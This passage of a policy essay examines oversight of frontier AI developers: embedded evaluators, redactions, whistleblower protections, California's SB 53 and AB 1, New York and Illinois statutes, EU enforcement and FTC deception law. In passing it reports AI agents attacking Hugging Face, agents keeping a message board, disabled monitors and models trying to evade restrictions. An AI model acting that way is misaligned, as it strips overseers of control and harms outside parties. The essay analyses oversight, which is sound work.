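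| Ending | An ongoing arrangement that Anthropic could end | Fixed pilots, such as six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo Research |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access falls short of what Altman promised and is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will at least publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo Research's similar right to explain the limits of its work.

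Access to staff is a particular problem. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the field has no standards for this work yet, and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

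Some limits on access are reasonable. A person studying deception in models does not need every employee's messages, and each additional login raises the risk of a leak. But an evaluator who can see only what the company expected to matter is unlikely to find problems the company missed. Charnock and colleagues suggest a better default, in which evaluators get whatever they request unless the company gives a specific reason for refusing.

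*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises OpenAI for voluntarily choosing credible partners but concludes that it has not met Altman's commitment. Both judgments seem fair. OpenAI and Transluce intend to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027, which will be a better test of whether the pilots lead to the access Altman promised.

### What reaches the public

METR published its first report under the new arrangement with Anthropic on 5 November. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but with much less certainty.

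METR could state its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Even narrow grounds for redaction can allow a company to remove much of the evidence.

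When a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give it the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Members of the public therefore have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see. That is still better than having only Anthropic's word, provided METR is competent and independent.

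An earlier METR review had no redactions, even though Anthropic could have vetoed the entire review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that METR made only minor changes after feedback from Anthropic and kept all its conclusions. But METR based the review on a single internal report. Evaluators with deeper access see more secrets, so their reports may need more redactions, which makes the number of redactions a poor measure of independence. A veto is more worrying than redactions because a company could use one to stop the public from learning that a critical review existed.

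OpenAI's agreement with Transluce lets Transluce examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but bars it from publishing any results about such models. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was used only internally. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone besides the company's managers will read them.

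Apollo Research cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company a say over some of the evidence most likely to embarrass it. Apollo Research can still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

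Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. A delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but it should have a fixed limit. Otherwise, a company could hold back a damaging report until after a release.

### Who can dismiss the evaluator

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that if METR were held to the rules for accountants, it would probably have to withdraw from checking Anthropic. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

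An earlier METR post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, said METR had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its role has grown since then, but its power over companies has not grown nearly as much. It can publish a warning, but it can't order a company such as Anthropic to do anything.

Financial pressure is probably a smaller problem for METR than for a commercial firm. By August 2026 METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it did not depend financially on any one company's goodwill. But even an evaluator that takes no fees needs access to do its work, and a company that dislikes a report could grant less access next time. Donors can also create conflicts, for instance if they own shares in an AI company, so evaluators have good reason to name their donors.

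The conflict of interest is clearer with Goodfire. OpenAI says the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the work resembles contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but it is still an awkward choice to judge OpenAI's training while helping to improve it.

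Financial auditing shows what can happen when auditors depend on their clients. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for the energy company Enron than from auditing it. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. In 2002 the US Congress restricted the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms and punish bad work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. They also want standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies.

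Those waiting periods would be difficult in such a small field. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should implement SB 53, lists one contributor who has since joined Anthropic, another who joined OpenAI and a third who now works for the California agency that receives incident reports. Long waiting periods would reduce conflicts of interest, but they could leave auditors short of people who understand how frontier companies work.

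Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. Both have daily access, but bank examiners work for a regulator. US law lets examiners of national banks investigate all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and the bank cannot remove them. National banks fund their main regulator through compulsory fees, which suggests that industry funding is workable for an evaluator if the company paying it cannot dismiss it.

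Authority alone isn't enough either. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Evaluators at AI companies therefore need somewhere to take findings that managers ignore. Charnock and colleagues recommend going first to the board or another oversight body, then to a government body if that fails. Transluce can already go to the OpenAI Foundation's committee, but that committee is part of the organisation that controls the company.

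### Employees as a source

Employees may know about a broken promise months before an evaluator arrives, but they risk their careers by reporting it. SB 53 therefore includes whistleblower protections.

California's SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, their managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

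Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The narrow eligibility is a serious limitation. If an engineer who builds software for customers discovers that somebody switched off Marlow's monitors, this part of the law may not cover them, because managing safety risks isn't their job. A contractor might not be covered either. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees outside this group when they report a violation of the law, so they are most exposed when they report something dangerous but legal.

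The threshold for danger could also deter covered people from reporting. An OpenAI employee who saw the agents' message board in May would have had good reason to report it, but might not have been sure it posed a catastrophic risk. That employee would have been safer under a rule that protected any honest report of a serious failure in safety controls.

SB 53's list of protected recipients does not include private evaluators, even those working inside the company, who may seem the obvious people for a worried employee to approach. OpenAI's rules on contact also make it harder for employees to approach evaluators informally. A law that relied on embedded evaluators would work better if it protected employees who spoke to them.

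### California's AB 1

On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a California bill that would make independent scrutiny compulsory by placing third-party auditors in major AI companies. Two advocacy groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, are co-sponsors (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). The bill would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026).

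*RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes AB 1 as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement". The bill would lower the training compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations and treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build increasingly capable successors, as a catastrophic risk. California's Department of Justice and Attorney General are co-sponsors, and some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have welcomed the bill.

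The main argument for AB 1 is that a company could no longer avoid scrutiny by declining to invite evaluators in. Anthropic and OpenAI have at least begun inviting them, while Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had offered only general support for the idea when Charnock and colleagues wrote in September. A legal duty would also reduce the disadvantage for a company that admits evaluators when its competitors do not. Evaluators who did not depend on an invitation would have less reason to soften a report in order to be asked back.

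One objection is that there may not be enough good auditors. METR's team at Anthropic has six people, and AB 1 would create demand at several companies at once. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls of mandatory audits. Brundage and colleagues, who favour auditing, warn that it could become "a checkbox exercise" if standards are low. A bad audit might do more harm than no audit, because it could make customers and officials less vigilant. These problems are a good reason to phase in the duty and inspect the auditors, but a weak reason to wait until there are enough auditors, since few people will train for the work without steady demand.

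The lower threshold could also burden developers whose models are well behind the frontier. Mowshowitz expects critics to argue that such rules favour the big companies, but he replies that the bill's meaningful restrictions fall only on frontier developers. The effect on smaller companies will depend on which duties apply at 10^25 operations and which apply only to the largest developers, and legislators can still change both. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill but expects legislators to fix some technical problems first.

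Congress could also override the bill. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, that would block for three years any state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody has formally introduced the draft, but if Congress passed it unchanged, it might conflict with some of the requirements California's new bills would place on developers.

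## Laws that bind companies to their own safety frameworks

AB 1 would add auditors to SB 53, an existing California law that requires large developers to write and publish their own safety rules and then follow them. If a developer breaks its rules, the state can sue it for a penalty. New York and Illinois have adopted the same mechanism, and the EU combines it with stricter duties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and cites similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

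Suppose Marlow's developer has promised in its framework that two outside organisations will test any model it rates High. Without a law binding it to the framework, the developer could cancel the tests a week before release and lose little except goodwill. With such a law, cancelling them is illegal even if Marlow never hurts anyone. The company has already decided how much testing the model needs, so a court would only have to check whether the company did what it wrote.

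Binding companies to their own safety frameworks spares lawmakers from writing technical rules that might be out of date within a year. It also lets a company make the law easier to obey by promising less.

### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, which AGORA reproduces in full, distinguishes frontier developers from large frontier developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

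SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish some basic facts about a new model and not to mislead people about catastrophic risk. The duty to have a framework and the statute's penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up with little revenue that trained an enormous model using investors' money could therefore ignore its duties without facing a penalty under the statute.

The framework must cover ten topics:

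- how the company uses national, international and industry standards;
- the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities;
- the safeguards it applies when it finds them;
- how it reviews test results and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- its use of outside assessors;
- how it updates the framework;
- the security of unreleased weights;
- its response to critical safety incidents;
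- the internal governance that makes all this happen;
- the risks of internal use, including a model getting around oversight.

The list is broad, and some voluntary frameworks covered less. But a company only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. It could cover the fifth item by writing that it uses outside assessors whenever it expects them to be helpful. The statute also doesn't require a company to name any result that would stop a release, although naming one was the most striking promise the companies made in Seoul.

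The framework only has to cover catastrophic risk, which the statute limits to three sources: a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A company can therefore leave out its promises about flattery, children's safety or bias.

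Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. Read literally, this would let Marlow's developer relax a rule, release Marlow under the relaxed rule the next day and explain the change nearly a month later. An attorney general could reply that a company must comply with its published framework, and that the relaxed version did not count until it was published. Requiring notice before a change would have avoided this argument.

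#### The report on each model

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every report must include the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to follow its framework. A developer can meet these requirements by publishing the information in a system card.

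This rule would have made it harder for Google to release Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before publishing its model card. Google might still have relied on the model's "experimental" label, because the statute's definition of deployment excludes giving a model to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it. But that exception seems a poor fit for a model that Google soon made available to users of its free app.

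The rule is weaker for updates such as the one to Gemini 3 Deep Think. A company has to explain in its framework how it decides when a modified model needs a new report, so it largely sets the criteria itself.

Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. They must also keep the full version for five years, which would let an investigator check later whether a redaction was justified.

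#### Misleading statements and penalties

SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. It isn't limited to official documents, so a statement in a blog post or an interview could violate the ban. A company has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

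A large developer can face a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how serious it is. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which rules out suits by customers, competitors and watchdogs such as the Midas Project. The statute gives nobody the power to halt a release.

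An earlier version of the bill had a ceiling of $10 million. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, legislators reduced it to $1 million, added the good-faith defence and made companies' assessments of internal use confidential. Anthropic supported the bill.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. That is a fair reading of the statute, which requires no audits or inspections. Large developers send the state confidential summaries about internal use, but they write those summaries themselves.

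### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. Illinois followed on 6 July. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws' definitions, requirements and means of enforcement as nearly identical. The laws use the same computation and revenue thresholds and require a framework covering the same ten topics.

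The main differences below come from the amended text published by the New York State Senate (2026) and from a comparison by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | Illinois: Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
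| Description of safety practices | How the company "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how the company "handles" each topic | How the company "approaches" each topic |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | Not required | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
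| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for breach of a framework | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

The Attorney General could cite the words "in detail" in New York's law to challenge in court a framework that gives each topic only one sentence. New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The office can adopt rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements, so the state could ask for more information without passing another statute. Large developers will pay the office's costs.

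Of the three laws, only Illinois's provides for regular audits of compliance. The auditor will see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law, although the company may forbid copying or require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to describe and explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

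A company can face a penalty for skipping the audit, but not simply for getting a bad result. But an auditor's signed account of how a company departed from its framework would give the Attorney General much of the evidence for a case. California's Attorney General has no comparable source of evidence.

### What EU law requires of the most capable models

The EU AI Act has a category called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold, and the Commission can add other models. Providers must evaluate these models, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models and their infrastructure secure.

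Unlike SB 53, EU law requires developers to reduce risks. If Marlow's developer had written a weak framework and followed it perfectly, it would probably have complied with the law in California, but it could still have broken EU law by leaving a serious risk unaddressed.

The code of practice supplies detail that the Act lacks. Companies that follow its safety chapter write a framework that divides each systemic risk into tiers, states which tiers are acceptable and sets out planned safeguards. They give the framework to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and send it a report on each model, normally before release. The code names four risks that companies must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. European officials can learn more than Californian officials,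 but the public may see only summaries, so outside critics learn less than they do in California.

#### What signing the code changes

Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply either way. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, while companies that haven't signed, such as Meta, have to persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects companies to have signed or to meet the substance of the code's three chapters in another way.

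Any fine would be for breaking the Act, because the code is not a law. But a company that has told the Commission it complies with the Act by following the code will struggle to explain why it ignored part of the code. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, which may help a company that tried to keep them.

### The Commission's powers and how it has used them

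The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, lists its four main powers: to demand documents and information, to evaluate a model and obtain access to do so, to order a company to correct a problem, and to impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market.

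The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing access to a model or supplying misleading information, which makes it risky to hide a problem from an investigation.

If a company offers to reduce a systemic risk while discussing it with the Commission, the Commission can also make that voluntary offer legally binding. If Marlow's developer had promised outside tests only in a blog post, this procedure could have turned that promise into an obligation. The American state laws, SB 53 and the two statutes modelled on it, have no equivalent.

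The Commission has limited capacity to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is six times the size of METR's team at Anthropic, but the unit has to cover every provider. It can get outside help through the Commission's separate channels for public complaints, reports from businesses that build on these models, and whistleblowers.

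The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports that all recipients had to answer questions about their general duties, and that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Some politicians were already impatient. Gao quotes Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complaining that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post.

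In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents. According to Uuk's summary, it asked how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

None of these steps was a fine. In an open letter, three civil-society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged the EU to follow its questions with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary. They also argued that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, which the EU needs to be able to verify.

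Four months is too short a time to conclude that the Commission will not use its stronger powers. Regulators normally ask questions before they punish anyone, and a badly prepared first case could fail in court. But a company deciding today whether to comply fully has no European fine to help it estimate the risk.

### Eight minutes of revenue

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported on in November. That is about $1 million every eight minutes. At the same rate, a year's revenue would be about $68 billion, and 3% of that is about $2 billion.

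| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time Anthropic needed to take in that much |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York or Illinois, a later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| California, one violation under the earlier bill | $10 million | 78 minutes |
| EU, on a year's turnover at this rate | About $2 billion | 11 days |

In this example, the maximum European penalty is about 2,000 times California's. It also rises with the company's revenue, whereas legislators would have to raise the state maximums. New York and Illinois can charge a company $1,000 a day for failing to file its registration statement, which equals about half a second of Anthropic's revenue.

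Whether a penalty deters anyone also depends on the chance of having to pay it. Suppose Marlow's developer earns as much as Anthropic, and the outside tests it promised would delay the release by a week. Suppose too that the delay would cost it only 1% of that week's revenue, or about $13 million. If its managers cared only about money, they would run the tests only if

chance of paying the fine × size of the fine > $13 million.

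In California, a $1 million fine would be too small to deter a violation even if it were certain. Under EU law, a $2 billion fine would be large enough if managers thought the chance of paying it was above about 0.65%.

This comparison probably overstates the European deterrent. The maximum fine is for the worst cases, and a week of skipped tests might lead to a much smaller one. The Act also bases the maximum on turnover from the previous financial year, which makes it small relative to current revenue for a company growing this fast. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. A year at that rate would give a maximum fine of about $168 million, an amount the company took in every 22 hours by the summer of 2026.

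The maximum fine may understate the American deterrent. SB 53 caps the penalty per violation but doesn't explain how to count violations, so a long-running failure might lead to several penalties. A lawsuit could also bring internal messages into court, upset customers and make the company's next promise harder to believe. For a large company, those consequences are likely to matter much more than the fine. But the deterrent depends on the Attorney General bringing a case, or at least on managers thinking one is likely.

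### The missing risk tiers

An allegation against OpenAI shows how the mechanism works in practice. In May 2026 the company published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it uses to comply with SB 53. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI promised in it to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. These match the four in the EU code. For each risk, OpenAI would place the model in one of three tiers, each requiring particular safeguards.

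OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. On 14 September Fortune reported the Midas Project's complaint that none of the system cards gave a risk tier. The group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It said that its older Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices align with particular regulations. It had assessed all three releases under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra Critical for cyber risk.

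For cyberattacks, this answer is reasonable in substance. Astra's card describes the tests, the result and the safeguards, so a reader learns far more from it than from a label such as "tier three". A court that found a violation might treat it as minor, since the penalty depends on severity.

The answer is much weaker for loss of control. The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that risk, so OpenAI has no rating under it to offer in place of a tier under the other document. OpenAI did publish tests of how often Astra tried to get round its restrictions. But a tier determines which safeguards the company must apply, and without one, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI applied the right ones. The statute also covers loss of control, because it includes a model evading its developer's control among the sources of catastrophic risk.

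OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. That might satisfy its framework, depending on what it promised to publish, but it would raise a problem under SB 53, which requires the report on a new model to summarise the results of the risk assessments a company carries out under its framework. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it has to explain why it did not follow its own procedure. Readers cannot tell from the system cards alone whether OpenAI assigned them.

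Describing the newer document as an explanation does not help OpenAI much either. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its framework and makes no exception for parts that the company considers a guide to its other policies. If OpenAI wanted the Preparedness Framework to be the binding document, it could have published that one to meet the law's requirement.

The possible penalty is small. By Forlini's account, OpenAI promised a tier in each of the four categories, or twelve across the three releases. OpenAI would pay at most $12 million if a court counted every missing tier as a separate violation, and at most $3 million if it counted each release once.

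Because the law required OpenAI to publish its rules, the Midas Project, a small non-profit, could find the problem by comparing them with three system cards, without a whistleblower or access to the company. But the non-profit could only publish its complaint and hope that the Attorney General would act.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic has also separated its legal duties from the voluntary promises in its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. For SB 53, it wrote a thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published shortly before the law took effect.

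Many of Anthropic's most specific promises are in its voluntary policy, including publishing a Risk Report every three to six months and delaying development in two defined situations. If Anthropic missed a Risk Report, critics could object, but California would find it hard to show that the company had broken the separate framework it adopted for SB 53.

Anthropic has a good reason to keep two documents. It revises its voluntary policy often and uses it to set goals that it may not reach. If every goal could lead to a lawsuit, its lawyers would want to remove the ambitious ones, and the public would lose a useful account of what the company is trying to do. But people who hear that California makes companies follow their safety frameworks may assume the law covers the better-known voluntary policy.

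California's Attorney General might challenge the division. SB 53 defines a framework as documented technical and organisational protocols for managing, assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The Responsible Scaling Policy arguably fits that definition, whatever Anthropic calls it. But the statute requires each company to publish "a" framework, which suggests that the company can choose one document. Treating every safety policy as binding would also discourage companies from publishing more than one.

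The ban on misleading statements is a more promising way to enforce company commitments. It covers what a company says about managing catastrophic risk in any document, including a voluntary one. If Anthropic wrote that it had completed a safety review when it had not, the state could act without proving that the review was part of the legal framework. Promises are harder to enforce this way, because a company can sincerely intend to keep a promise and later change its mind.

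SB 53 can penalise a company for breaking a rule in its safety framework, but it does little to stop the company from removing the rule first. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on 24 February 2026, nearly eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Even if the promise had been in the framework the law requires, Anthropic would only have had to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It published both immediately.

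### Do these laws reward weak promises?

A legal penalty gives lawyers another reason to prefer vague promises. A promise by Marlow's developer to use outside testers "where appropriate" would cover the required topic as fully as a promise of 20 working days of testing, and the developer would be far less likely to break the law.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that it is "totally up to [the companies] to choose what the rules are". OpenAI and Anthropic have both written separate compliance documents. Anthropic's is thinner than its voluntary policy, and OpenAI's relies heavily on phrases such as "as appropriate". This is what one would expect if legal risk made companies promise less.

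This doesn't prove that the law weakened companies' promises. Companies wrote weak frameworks before any of these laws existed, and Anthropic said it dropped its promise to pause mainly because of competition. OpenAI's compliance document also includes a category for loss of control, which its older framework lacked. The law may have weakened some promises and led companies to make others they would have left out.

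Raising fines alone could lead companies to make fewer or vaguer commitments. A fine worth eight minutes of revenue gives a company little reason to keep its commitments, but also little reason to avoid making them. If California raised the maximum to 3% of turnover and changed nothing else, a company would risk a much larger fine for every precise commitment in its framework. Higher fines therefore need to come with minimum requirements for what a framework contains. The EU has both, at least on paper, because companies there must reduce systemic risks whatever their frameworks say. New York could move in that direction if its new office demands more detail.

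California could also require companies to give notice before they relax one of their own rules. Legislators could do this without deciding what counts as a good test.

### The case for learning first

Supporters of SB 53 accept that it leaves a lot to companies and think that is suitable for an early law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the working group that Newsom convened, recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains that lawmakers risk locking in rules that don't work if they act too early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. It argues that making companies disclose their methods and results can produce the evidence for better rules later.

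*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank often sceptical of regulation, similarly calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Anthropic's history supports this. The company has since abandoned its 2023 rule on self-replication, but if a legislature had copied that rule into a statute, other companies might still be following it.

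The argument holds only if the evidence reaches people who can use it. Much of what companies send to California is confidential. The state's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised, combined information about incidents each year from January 2027, and the first such reports in New York and Illinois are due in 2028 and 2029. If few events meet the definition of a critical safety incident, there will be little to report. The Carnegie report, which is broadly favourable to SB 53, also recommends that California make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

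The companies have not generally resisted this kind of law. MultiState reports that OpenAI has endorsed the state laws as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". In August 2026, the month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI called for a stronger SB 53. Its support may be sincere, and it may also reflect how small a burden the present law imposes. A company that expects to do what the law requires anyway has reason to want its competitors to do the same.

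OpenAI's call is still some evidence that learning is under way. SB 53 had been in force for only eight months when OpenAI, which it regulates, asked for more regulation, and by December a California legislator had introduced AB 1. The case for starting with a modest law will be much weaker if the state finds the gaps and doesn't close them.

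## Using general law against broken promises

If Marlow's developer made its promise about outside testing only in a blog post, SB 53's duty to follow a published framework might not cover the promise, but breaking it could still be illegal. Older laws against deceiving consumers and investors apply to AI companies as they do to other businesses. These laws don't require a company to test its models, but they can make it liable for falsely claiming that it does.

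### What counts as deception

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, set out its test for deception in 1983. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, and it presumes that explicit claims and claims about safety are material.

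The customers can be organisations. In 2024 the FTC accused Evolv Technologies of exaggerating how well its AI-based scanners detected weapons, and the settlement let some schools cancel their contracts.

A broken promise fits this test less neatly than a false claim about a product, because the company may have meant the promise when it made it. The FTC has faced this problem since the late 1990s in cases about privacy. If a website promises not to share its customers' data and then shares it, the FTC treats the promise as deceptive. It could treat a safety promise the same way. Consider three statements that Marlow's developer might publish:

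- "Two outside organisations will test every High-rated model for at least 20 working days before release."
- "We aim to involve outside testers where appropriate."
- "Two outside organisations tested Marlow for 20 working days and found no serious weaknesses."

The firm promise to test every High-rated model would mislead people if the company released Marlow untested while the post was still online. A hospital that read the post would reasonably assume the tests had been done, and might well choose a different model if it knew they hadn't. The FTC's case would be strongest if managers had already decided to skip the tests when the company published the post. It would be much weaker if the company had publicly withdrawn the promise before the release, although a customer who had already signed a long contract might still have a fair complaint.

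The company's statement that it aims to involve testers "where appropriate" is very hard to prove false. The FTC would need evidence such as a message from a manager telling staff never to use outside testers. If the company never found testing appropriate, a reasonable reader could hardly claim that it had promised more.

The claim about past testing is the easiest to enforce, because contracts and access logs would show whether the organisations had 20 working days. The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. Even a literally true claim could be deceptive if the company left out something important, for instance that the testers found six jailbreaks and the company decided not to call any of them serious.

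Only the FTC can sue under Section 5, so misled customers depend on the agency to act. For a first offence, it can usually get an order to stop the practice but not a fine, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that it could no longer use the court procedure it had most often used to recover consumers' money. But an order typically lasts 20 years, and a company that breaks it can face large fines. Facebook settled charges in 2011 that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

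### The FTC's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

Technology leaders signed an accord on self-regulation at the White House on 29 September 2026. News of an FTC investigation into AI developers came the next day (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). The agency had opened the investigation earlier in the year, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026).

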